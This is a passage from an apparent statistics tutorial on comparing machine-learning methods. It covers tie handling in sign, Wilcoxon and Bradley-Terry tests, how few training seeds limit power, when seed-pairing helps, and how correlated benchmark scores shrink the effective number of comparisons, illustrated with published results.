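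In their simulations of ten comparisons, with an average of five ties, four wins and one loss, this trinomial test detected the advantage 31% of the time, compared with 19% for the sign test with ties excluded. But the estimate of p₀ is uncertain in such small samples. Adding ten ties to nine wins and one loss also lowers the trinomial test's p-value from 0.021 to 0.017, which is odd if you see ties as evidence of equality.

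Dropping exact ties is a reasonable default when testing whether a difference is more than chance, because ties favor neither method. But a claim that method A usually wins should be based on its share of all settings, including ties. Nine wins in 20 settings is less than half, so it cannot support that claim even if the p-value is small.

### Demšar's 14 data sets

In Demšar's comparison of two versions of a decision-tree program, the tuned version has ten wins, two losses and two ties. Dropping the ties leaves ten wins in 12, which gives p = 2 × 79/4,096 = 0.039. Splitting the ties gives the earlier 11 wins in 14, with p = 0.057. The result is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if the ties are dropped.

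Demšar's table of two-tailed critical values nevertheless accepts 11 wins in 14. Exact calculation requires 12, as does a textbook table, Addison-Wesley's *Critical Values for the Sign Test*. The discrepancy is not confined to this case:

| Record that Demšar's table accepts at 0.05 | Exact two-sided p | Wins needed in a two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 | Impossible with 5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.070 | 8 |
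| 11 of 14 | 0.057 | 12 |
| 13 of 18 | 0.096 | 14 |

For 5 to 22 data sets, Demšar's values are the same as the one-tailed values in the Addison-Wesley table. A one-tailed test looks for an advantage in one direction only, so its p-value is half the two-tailed value, here 0.029. The one-tailed test is legitimate if the researcher named the expected winner in advance and would have treated any result in the other direction as no evidence of a difference. A researcher who would have reported whichever version came out ahead needs the two-tailed value.

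### Zero differences in the Wilcoxon test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the margins by size and then uses their signs, so it needs a rule for margins of zero, which have no sign. Frank Wilcoxon deleted them and ranked the rest from 1. According to *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), this is still the default in software packages. In 1959 John Pratt proposed ranking all the margins, including the zeros, and then deleting the zeros. If there are two zeros, the smallest remaining margin has rank 3 instead of 1.

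Pratt noticed that under Wilcoxon's rule, better results for a method can weaken the evidence in its favor. Suppose that A wins ten settings by 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.1 points, and loses two, by 0.1 and 2.0 points. The losses have ranks 1 and 12, which sum to 13, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.042. If A scores 0.1 points higher in every setting, the smaller loss becomes a tie and drops out. The other loss is then the largest of 11 margins, so its rank is 11, and p rises to 0.054. Under Pratt's rule, the loss keeps rank 12, the wins have ranks 2 to 11, and p falls to 0.038, as it should when A's results improve.

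Pratt's rule doesn't count ties as evidence of equality either. In the heart-rate data of Dey and colleagues, its p-value falls from 0.011 without ties to 0.0045 with 22 ties. Many ties raise all the other ranks by the same amount, so those ranks become proportionally closer and the test behaves more like a count of wins.

Nonzero margins of equal size stay in the test and share an average rank, which depends on the rule for zeros. In Demšar's data, the margins of +0.005 and −0.005 each get rank 1.5 under Wilcoxon's rule (the average of 1 and 2) and 3.5 under Pratt's (the average of 3 and 4). Standard tables assume that all ranks are different, so when margins tie, an exact p-value requires a new count of the possible sign patterns.

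For these 14 data sets, the choice of rule hardly matters. The losses have a rank sum of 6.5 under Wilcoxon's rule (p = 0.007) and 10.5 under Pratt's (p = 0.008). Demšar's rule, which splits the zeros evenly, gave p of about 0.011. Zeros always occupy the lowest ranks, so two of them have little influence, whereas in the sign test a tie counts as much as the largest win. Demšar warns against rounding scores to one or two decimals before a Wilcoxon test, because the resulting ties reduce the test's power.

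### Ties in Bradley-Terry models

Researchers who compare many methods often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The probabilities that i beats j and that j beats i add up to 1, so the model leaves no probability for a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that earlier chatbot rankings counted a tie as half a win for each side.

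Roger Davidson's extension of 1970 gives ties a probability of their own. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes it as

P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)),

P(i and j tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ)).

The parameter ν determines how common ties are. With ν = 0, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. For any fixed ν, two equally strong methods tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows.

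Strengths of 9 and 1 with ν = 10/3 fit the 9–1–10 record exactly. The denominator is 9 + 1 + (10/3) × 3 = 20, so the probabilities are 9/20, 1/20 and 10/20. Leaving out the ties would give the same 9-to-1 ratio of strengths. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains this by dividing Davidson's model into two steps: whether there is a tie, and who wins if there isn't.

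P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper had proposed a different extension in 1967, in which ties arise because a difference is too small to notice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) recounts that they had in mind judges whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough". Their formula is P(i beats j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + κπⱼ), where κ is at least 1 and a larger κ means a wider range of unnoticeable differences. For the 9–1–10 record, κ is 4.8 and the ratio of strengths is only 3.9 to 1, because this model treats the ten ties as evidence that the methods are close. Counting each tie as half a win gives 14 to 6, or 2.3 to 1. Rao and Kupper's model is the more natural description of practical ties, where a threshold decides what counts as a win.

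Wainer tested four ways of handling ties in a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a range of plausible strengths for each method. The first counts a tie as a win for both methods, the second counts it as half a win for each, the third ignores it, and the fourth uses Davidson's model. On the largest collection, with 16 algorithms and 132 data sets, the 90% intervals should have contained about 90% of the observed win counts. They contained 95%, 92% and 85% with the first three approaches, but only 38% with Davidson's model. Wainer found the first three equivalent and arbitrarily chose half-wins, rounding up. A record of 9 wins, 8 losses and 3 ties therefore becomes 11 wins and 10 losses, which is 21 results from 20 data sets.

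Wainer calls the poor fit of Davidson's model unexpected. It may have fit poorly because many of the ties depended on the data set, not on how closely matched the algorithms were. In the 20-data-set comparison, a single decision tree lost to LightGBM on 17 data sets and tied with it on the other three because both had a printed accuracy of 1.000. Davidson's model has no term for easy data sets, so its poor fit here is weak evidence against using it where ties reflect similar performance.

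### Choosing the threshold

Treating small differences as ties can change the result as much as the rule for counting ties can. In Wainer's comparison, LightGBM leads XGBoost by nine wins to eight, with three ties. If differences below half a percentage point count as ties, each program has four wins based on the printed scores. With a threshold of one percentage point, XGBoost leads by three wins to one. None of these results is statistically significant, but a researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could report a win for either program or a draw.

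Demšar's data allow a similar choice of p-values:

| Differences that count as ties | Wins–losses–ties | p, ties dropped | p, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero only | 10–2–2 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| Below 0.006 | 9–1–4 | 0.021 | 0.057 |
| Below 0.009 | 7–0–7 | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| Below 0.010 | 6–0–8 | 0.031 | 0.180 |
| Below 0.020 | 5–0–9 | 0.063 | 0.267 |

The two losses are small, so a suitable threshold removes both and leaves only wins. Someone who can choose the row and column could report a p-value anywhere from 0.016 to 0.267. Each p-value is valid only if the researcher would have used the same threshold and rule whatever the scores had been.

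Wainer removes some of this freedom by calculating a threshold for each data set. Two algorithms tie if their average accuracies differ by no more than 0.4 times the typical standard deviation of their scores across splits of the data. On one data set, LightGBM scored 0.525 and XGBoost 0.524, with standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.029. The threshold is 0.4 × √((0.018² + 0.029²)/2), or 0.010, so the two algorithms tie.

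A threshold set by a formula is harder to adjust to the results, but this one discards small wins whose repetition could be informative, just as counting only significant wins does. It also improved Wainer's predictions only slightly. With five algorithms and 20 data sets, the model's 90% intervals contained 39% of the win rates later observed on new data sets, and adding the threshold raised this to 44%. A threshold for practical ties should be based on the smallest difference that would affect a decision, which doesn't depend on how noisy the experiment was.

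Researchers can spare readers most of these difficulties by reporting wins, losses and ties separately, along with the tie rule, the threshold and when they chose it. Readers can apply any of the rules to Demšar's data if the result is given as "10 wins, 2 losses, 2 ties", but they can't see the two ties in "eleven wins in 14". Unrounded scores also let readers try other thresholds. For small test sets, researchers should report raw counts beside the percentages, because "five refusals in ten against two in ten" is much harder to overinterpret than a 30-point lead.

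## What can three or five seeds show?

Training is expensive, so benchmark papers often run each method only three or five times per setting. That is enough to detect a large difference between two methods but rarely a small one, and it gives only a rough idea of how much the runs vary.

### The lowest possible p-value

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B with the same three seeds, and A scores higher each time. One method wins every time in two of the eight possible patterns of wins, so the sign test gives p = 2/8 = 0.25. With n seeds, the lowest possible p-value is 2/2ⁿ. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test has the same minimum because it also counts patterns of signs.

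If A's runs aren't paired with B's, the researcher can use a permutation test, which compares the observed gap between the methods with the gap under each of the C(6, 3) = 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. If A's worst run beats B's best, only the actual division and the one that swaps the two groups produce a gap this large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

| Runs per method | Lowest p, paired sign test | Lowest p, unpaired permutation test |
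|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

With three runs per method, neither test can reach p = 0.05, however large the margin. The permutation test needs at least four runs per method, and the sign test needs at least six. The permutation test can give a lower p-value from the same number of runs because its most extreme result requires every run of A to beat every run of B, while the sign test only requires A to win within each pair. With five runs per method, that means winning 25 comparisons rather than five.

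### What the t-test assumes

The t-test has no such minimum. DACE, a method for making language models refuse harmful requests, trains a model against a second model that learns to attack it. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with MAGIC, an earlier one of the same kind, using three runs of each. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the MAGIC models gave unsafe responses 19.8%, 21.2% and 18.1% of the time, and the DACE models 6.8%, 6.2% and 7.6%. The permutation test gives p = 0.10, as it would for any gap, however small, if all three DACE rates were lower than all three MAGIC rates. But the averages differ by 12.8 points with a standard error of 0.98, so t = 13.0 and the t-test gives p = 0.0002, or 0.001 in Welch's version, which lets the two methods vary by different amounts.

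The t-test's p-value is much lower because the test assumes that each method's scores follow a normal distribution. Scores far from the average are extremely rare in such a distribution, so chance would almost never produce a gap of 13 standard errors. Six scores are too few to check whether the assumption is true.

The assumption that noise between seeds is symmetric is sometimes clearly doubtful. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek-reasoning runs scored more than seven points below the other two, which were almost equal. The low run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional training failure rather than symmetric noise.

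Suppose one run in three fails in this way and two identical methods get three runs each. The chance that all of one method's runs succeed and all of the other's fail is 2 × (2/3)³ × (1/3)³, or 2.2%. The runs within each group would differ by only a fraction of a point, so the t-test would typically give a p-value below one in a million, even though this result happens about once in 46 attempts. The permutation test would give 0.10.

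For chance failures to explain DACE's lead, all three MAGIC runs would have to have failed and all three DACE runs succeeded. If the methods were equally likely to fail, a complete split in either direction would happen at most about 3% of the time, whatever the failure rate. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but six runs can't justify a figure as precise as 0.0002.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one run in ten collapses, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and five runs 59% of the time. A method that fails this often will usually look stable in a results table.

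### How well do a few runs measure variation?

If scores are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the standard deviation measured from n runs and σ is the true standard deviation. For three runs, this value falls between 0.0506 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for σ is therefore s√(2/7.38) to s√(2/0.0506), or 0.52 to 6.3 times s.

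| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. An estimate from three runs is less than half the true standard deviation 22% of the time, and an estimate from five runs is that low 9% of the time.

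Three runs probably understated the variation between runs in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026), which fine-tuned a model to pick the one true statement about an image from three candidates. With 2,000 training examples, the three runs had an average error rate of 3.97% and a standard deviation of 0.12 points. An earlier run with seed 42 had an error rate of 4.9%, almost eight standard deviations above that average. Including it raises the standard deviation to 0.48 points. This is within the interval for the standard deviation from three runs, which extends to 6.3 × 0.12 = 0.75 points, but a reader who saw only "± 0.12" would have thought such a run practically impossible.

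The same uncertainty affects claims that one method is more stable than another. With three runs per method, a standard test of variances reaches p = 0.05 only if one standard deviation is more than six times the other. On the disguised requests, MAGIC's standard deviation is 1.55 points and DACE's is 0.70, a ratio of 2.2 (p = 0.34).

### How many runs are enough?

The number of runs needed depends on the ratio of the margin to the run-to-run variation. Let Δ be the true margin and σ the standard deviation of each method's runs. The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 0.05 level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. A researcher who wants 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) needs the true margin to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold:

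Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (2.80σ/Δ)² = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

| True margin | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Twice the run-to-run variation | 4 |
| Equal to it | 16 |
| Half of it | 63 |
| A quarter of it | 252 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number because it treats σ as known. A t-test needs 6, 17 and 64 runs in the first three cases. If the margin equals the run-to-run variation, a t-test detects it only 16% of the time with three runs per method and 29% of the time with five.

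In the invented example from the start, detecting a true lead of 0.4 points in one setting would take 15.7 × (0.6/0.4)² runs per method, which rounds up to 36. Each row of the table has only five runs per method, though the ten rows together have 50.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the same formula with 90% power. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm the largest effect they had been interpreting, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They lacked the resources for either. These numbers are very uncertain because the standard deviation comes from only three runs. Across its 95% interval, the number of seeds needed for the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400.

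Enough runs can still establish a difference between methods that is smaller than the range between seeds. One effect of the training recipe in the study is 6.9 points, less than the 7.7-point range of the three identical runs, but it is significant (p = 0.0008) because the estimate uses 15 separately trained models.

### Does the same seed number make a pair?

Many papers train every method with seeds 0, 1 and 2 and compare the results seed by seed. This pairing is useful only if a seed that raises one method's score also tends to raise the other's.

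To compare methods A and B seed by seed, the two programs must first make the same random choices. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, which the program uses in order. If method B draws extra numbers to alter its training images, its later draws will differ from method A's, which may change the order of the data. Researchers can prevent this by using a separate random generator for each purpose. If the methods use different network architectures, they still cannot share initial weights.

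The shared choices must also affect both methods similarly, but training often amplifies small differences until little of that common effect remains. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model three times with the same reinforcement-learning method and the same data in the same order. The runs were nearly the same in the first round but collapsed into endless repetition after one, two and three updates respectively. If runs of a single method can diverge like this, a shared data order is unlikely to keep runs of two different methods similar.

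If the two methods' scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation of each method. The number of seeds needed for 80% power is then 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)², where Δ is the margin between the methods. When Δ equals σ, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of seeds from 16 to 8. If the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't reduce this number and makes the test weaker. With three runs per method, pairing raises the t-value needed for significance from 2.78 to 4.30, so a margin would typically have to be 3.5σ instead of 2.3σ to be significant.

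Researchers can check whether pairing runs by seed helped by comparing the standard deviation of the paired differences with √(s_A² + s_B²), the value expected if the runs are independent, where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two methods' results. In Hoque and Hossain's study, the seed determined the initial values of the trainable weights, the data order and the random dropping of connections during training. For three seeds, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,600 examples changed the error rate by −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 points. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.35, and the expected value for independent runs is √(0.12² + 0.31²) = 0.33. Three seeds are too few to measure the correlation between paired runs precisely, but there is no sign that matching the seeds removed any noise.

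Runs can be paired by data split as well as by seed. If each repetition uses a new split and both methods get the same one, a difficult split will usually lower both scores. But the three rows for DACE and MAGIC are not pairs. One MAGIC result comes from its developers' published run and the other two from runs by Yu and colleagues, so a DACE run and a MAGIC run with the same label (1, 2 or 3) don't correspond.

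### How much does robustness vary with the seed?

Robustness scores can vary much more from run to run than ordinary accuracy does. For Le and Cao's digit-recognition networks, the share of provably safe images had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points across runs.

Scores vary this much between seeds partly because the score falls steeply as the allowed perturbation grows. The average share dropped from 81.6% at a perturbation of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A network that tolerates perturbations one seventh larger than average can therefore score about 30 points higher. Networks from different seeds may differ only moderately in how much perturbation they withstand, but get very different scores on a benchmark that tests a single perturbation size.

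Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to classify by whether they contained frost. The standard deviation there was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the perturbation size. They also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points. With a standard deviation of 11.8 points, detecting the largest of these gains with 80% power would take 23 runs per method, and detecting the smallest would take 526.

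The comparison is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute the 11 papers. Le and Cao used the highest standard deviation they found at any perturbation size, and measured it on small networks without special training for robustness. The surveyed methods may vary much less.

Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. These networks differ in robustness, and only more training runs can average out those differences. For the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31, which suggests that more of the variation came from the choice of images. More test images might therefore help there.

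With other tests, the direction of an effect can be stable even if its size isn't. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on two harmless collections of questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning increased the share substantially in every case, but for one combination the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. A single run would have been enough to show that fine-tuning made the models less safe, but not to compare two defences that differ by five percentage points.

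Smaller effects in the same study were less certain. Choosing words more randomly made the Llama-based models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite. Agreement between seeds also didn't mean that the main result would hold for other training data. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in one dataset with Llama's own, fine-tuning made the model slightly safer after one pass through the data and only slightly less safe after several.

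Variation can also grow as the test moves further from the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is reliable. A score of 1 means that the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 means chance. They trained two types of probe with five seeds each and tested them on the same set of science questions:

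| Training data | Middle-layer probe: average (standard deviation) | Final-layer probe: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.03) |
| Mixture of other data sets | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.12) |
| Different tasks only | 0.29 (0.10) | −0.02 (0.18) |

A researcher who planned the hardest test using the variation on familiar data would assume a standard deviation of 0.03, but the actual value on that test is 0.10 for the middle-layer probe and 0.18 for the final-layer probe. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the researcher would need about 11 times as many runs as planned for the middle-layer probe and 36 times as many for the final-layer probe.

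Single runs exaggerated the difference between the probes. In the hardest test, the first seed gave 0.35 for the middle-layer probe and −0.33 for the final-layer probe, a gap of 0.68, but the five-seed averages differ by only 0.31. The middle-layer probe is still ahead by 3.4 standard errors, so the extra seeds confirmed the order but cut the estimated advantage by more than half.

Averaging over three data sets reduced the middle-layer probe's standard deviation in the hardest test from 0.10 to 0.05. That is close to the 0.10/√3 = 0.06 expected if the variation between seeds were equally large on each data set and unrelated between them. An average over several tests may therefore be fairly stable even if the individual results aren't, but a claim about one test still requires repeated runs of that test.

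### Three comparisons repeated with more seeds

Three studies from 2026 repeated a comparison with more seeds, and their outcomes differed. In the first, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the order of the methods stayed the same. Kim, Chung and colleagues trained language models on documents chosen by the UCE-filter, which selects documents whose word frequencies resemble those of seven target tests. They compared it with random selection and with DSIR, an earlier selection method, for two document collections and two model sizes.

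Over three training seeds, the filter beat DSIR on the target tests by 1.70 to 3.25 points. Each of the four margins was at least five times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. Kim and colleagues also repeated the selection of documents with different seeds, and the order of the methods was the same every time. The filter's first place is well supported, but the order of the other methods is less certain, since random selection and DSIR scored 62.80 and 62.77 in one of the four comparisons. On four tests that the filter did not target, its lead over random selection was as small as 0.76 points, too small to distinguish from chance with three runs.

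The ranking reversed in the second comparison. Xu and colleagues studied two ways for a language model to learn from its own solutions to mathematics problems. STaR keeps the solutions that reach the known correct answer, and majority voting keeps those that agree with the model's most common answer. They measured the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve, divided by the number it gained, so lower is better.

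| Seed | STaR | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.33 |

After one seed, majority voting appeared to do less damage than STaR. With the next two seeds, majority voting destroyed more abilities than it added, while STaR did not. These three seeds do not show that STaR is better on this measure. A permutation test on the averages gives p = 0.30, and STaR's two wins and one loss provide no evidence in a sign test.

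Xu and colleagues could have reported a much smaller p-value by pooling the individual problems from the two later seeds, which gives p = 0.0076. They reject this figure because it ignores the variation between seeds. Testing one trained model on hundreds of problems can't replace additional training runs, because the same random seed affects all of its answers. They conclude only that the design of majority voting does not by itself determine whether it does more harm than good.

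In the third study, an apparent trend vanished. With seed 42, Hoque and Hossain's error rate fell from 4.9% with 2,000 training examples to 3.9% with 2,348 and 3.5% with 2,600, then rose to 4.0% with 3,000. The first drop looked significant, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to −0.1 points, but that interval covered only the choice of test items, not the effect of retraining the model.

Hoque and Hossain then trained each model size with three new seeds. The average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03%, 4.07% and 4.07%, a range of one test item in 1,000. With seed 42, the range was 14 items in 1,000. The best size also varied by seed. It was important to leave seed 42 out of the new averages, because a run that suggested a pattern is not independent evidence for it.

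The amount of data may still matter despite the new runs. For the change from 2,000 to 2,600 examples, an unpaired t-test on the three new seeds gives a 95% interval from about 4 fewer errors per 1,000 items to 6 more. This rules out the improvement of 14 errors per 1,000 seen with seed 42, but not a small improvement. Hoque and Hossain say that three seeds per size can exclude only large effects.

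### Large and small margins in one study

A single study can contain both margins that three seeds can establish and margins that they can't. Yu and colleagues report several for DACE and MAGIC:

| Test | Difference between averages, in points | Standard deviation, MAGIC | Standard deviation, DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to disguised requests | 12.83 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Wins against a reference model in general tasks | 2.78 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
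| Following instructions | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The first margin is more than eight times the larger standard deviation, and the second is 2.5 times. For the second test, a t-test gives p = 0.02 and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 4.9 points. DACE is probably better on that test, but its lead could be negligible or nearly twice the reported size. DACE's worst run beat MAGIC's best on both tests, so the permutation test gives the same p-value, 0.10, for both.

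Yu and colleagues treat the last two differences as noise and claim only that DACE preserves these abilities. For harmless requests, the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points, so the data rule out a large loss relative to MAGIC but not a loss of half a point.

Other results in the study have less support. To find out which parts of DACE matter, Yu and colleagues added them one at a time, running each version once. Letting the model practise on stored attacks reduced unsafe responses by 2.0 points, giving the attacker a list of strategies by another 2.8, and rewarding the attacker for using varied strategies by a further 8.2. If these versions' results vary between runs as much as MAGIC's, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.55 × √2 = 2.2 points. Only the 8.2-point reduction is clearly larger than that.

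Even the 12.8-point lead depends on which program judges the responses, and new seeds do not vary that. The judge was the same program that had provided the reward during training. When Yu and colleagues had two other programs judge one run of each method, DACE led by 21 points with WildGuard and by half a point with GPT-4o.

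## Which repetitions count as separate evidence?

New seeds repeat only the parts of an experiment that the seed controls. Benchmarks also repeat measurements by testing the same trained model many times, which takes much less compute than training it again. ImageNet-C gives 75 scores per network, one for each of 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Suppose a researcher trains one network with method A and one with method B, and A's network wins 60 of the 75 comparisons. The sign test gives a p-value below one in a million, but the researcher has run each method only once, and if A's network came out unusually robust by chance, that would have helped it in all 75 comparisons.

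### Corruptions that test the same thing

The 75 scores would be closely related even without this luck. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far robustness to one corruption carries over to another. For each pair of corruptions, they compared a network trained partly on images with the first corruption, one trained partly on images with the second, and one trained only on clean images. The overlap score is how much training on one corruption improves robustness to the other, as a share of the improvement from training on that other corruption directly. It is 1 if the two corruptions are identical and 0 if training on one doesn't help with the other.

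The three types of noise in ImageNet-C overlapped strongly, as did the wider group of corruptions that damage an image's texture, which also includes blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. The three noises, four blurs and pixelation contributed most to the overlap and account for 40 of the 75 scores. A method that protects against damaged texture could therefore win more than half of the comparisons for that reason alone.

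Laugros and colleagues then tested four published networks trained for robustness. Their error scores were 10 to 22 points lower than a standard network's on these eight corruptions, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the other seven. On two new corruptions that didn't overlap with any in ImageNet-C (a plain border around the image and a plain square covering part of it), three of the four networks did worse than the standard one.

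### The effective number of comparisons

A short calculation shows how much correlation reduces the value of repeated comparisons. Suppose that each of n margins has variance σ² and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average margin:

Var(average) = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent margins would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of comparisons:

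m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty comparisons with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry the weight of 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones.

| Correlation between margins | 20 comparisons | 75 comparisons | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 75 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the number of comparisons n grows, the effective number of independent comparisons approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million comparisons provide no more evidence than two independent ones.

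In practice, some pairs of margins are more strongly correlated than others. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between severities of the same corruption and 0.3 between different corruptions. Each of the 75 margins then has a correlation of 0.9 with four others and 0.3 with the remaining 70, so the effective number of independent margins is 75/(1 + 4 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.3), or about 2.9.

The correlation in these formulas is between the random errors in the margins, not between the raw scores. Margins exclude shared difficulty, so their errors are correlated mostly because they come from the same two training runs, and partly because ImageNet-C makes every corrupted version from the same photos. If the shared error has variance v and the separate error in each margin has variance w, then ρ = v/(v + w). A researcher with one network per method can't estimate v, and therefore can't calculate ρ, however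 many corruptions the benchmark contains.

Correlation is especially damaging to the sign test. Suppose A and B are equally good, the errors are normally distributed, and ρ = 0.5, so the shared luck and the separate noise have the same variance. A wins a comparison whenever the shared luck in its favor is greater than the separate noise against it. Over 20 comparisons, A's number of wins therefore depends only on where the shared luck ranks among 20 draws of noise from the same distribution. All 21 ranks are equally likely, so A is as likely to win all 20 as exactly ten.

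The probability that one method or the other wins at least 15 times, which the sign test treats as significant, is then 12/21, or 57%, instead of 4%. Even the probability that one of them wins every time is 2/21, or 9.5%. A simple remedy is to average all 75 scores of each network into one number and treat the trained networks as the repetitions.

### Matching the repetition to the claim

The 75 scores still show whether one trained network is more robust than another across many corruptions, which would be enough for someone choosing between the two. But a claim about a training method needs results that vary in whatever the claim is meant to cover.

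| What the researcher repeats | What a consistent result supports |
|---|---|
| The same test on the same model | The measurement is reproducible |
| The test with new items | This model beats that one on inputs of this kind |
| Fine-tuning, from the same base model | The method tends to win with this base model |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | The method tends to win with base models produced in this way |
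| The comparison with other base models | The advantage doesn't depend on one size or architecture |
| The comparison with other data sets, shifts or attacks | The advantage extends to other tasks and threats |

The word "seed" can refer to several of these. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports that one model's scores over three seeds had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. But all three runs used the same trained model and the same questions, and the model always gave its most likely answer. The paper therefore presents the small variation as evidence that the scores are reproducible, and warns against using it to judge whether two models differ.

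When several levels vary at once, the analysis has to include all of them. *The MultiBERTs*, a 2021 study of repeated pretraining runs of the language model BERT, offers a method for this, the Multi-Bootstrap, which compares training procedures while allowing for the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited number of test items. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the recalculated results shows how much the original result could have varied.

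### How much does each source contribute?

In 2021, researchers who repeated their training runs usually varied only the initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues tested this practice on two image tasks, two language tasks and one immunology prediction task. For each source of variation inside training, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as resampling the data.

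They also compared these lower-compute repetitions with ideal ones, which use a new data split, new seeds and a new hyperparameter search each time. Runs that share a data split and a hyperparameter search have correlated errors, so the variance formula above applies. On every task, even up to 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were worth at most about two ideal repetitions. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

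Using new data splits raised the limit to between two and ten ideal repetitions, depending on the task. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search raised it to between two and 100. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours of computing, while a hundred ideal repetitions took 1,070. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible within a fixed budget, instead of running more seeds while holding everything else constant.

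The networks in that study were small by current standards, and the relative size of the sources of variation can differ in large language models. In the Greek-reasoning experiments, Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error from their 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points and found that variation between training runs was about twice as large, so adding questions would have done little to make their comparisons of training recipes more reliable.

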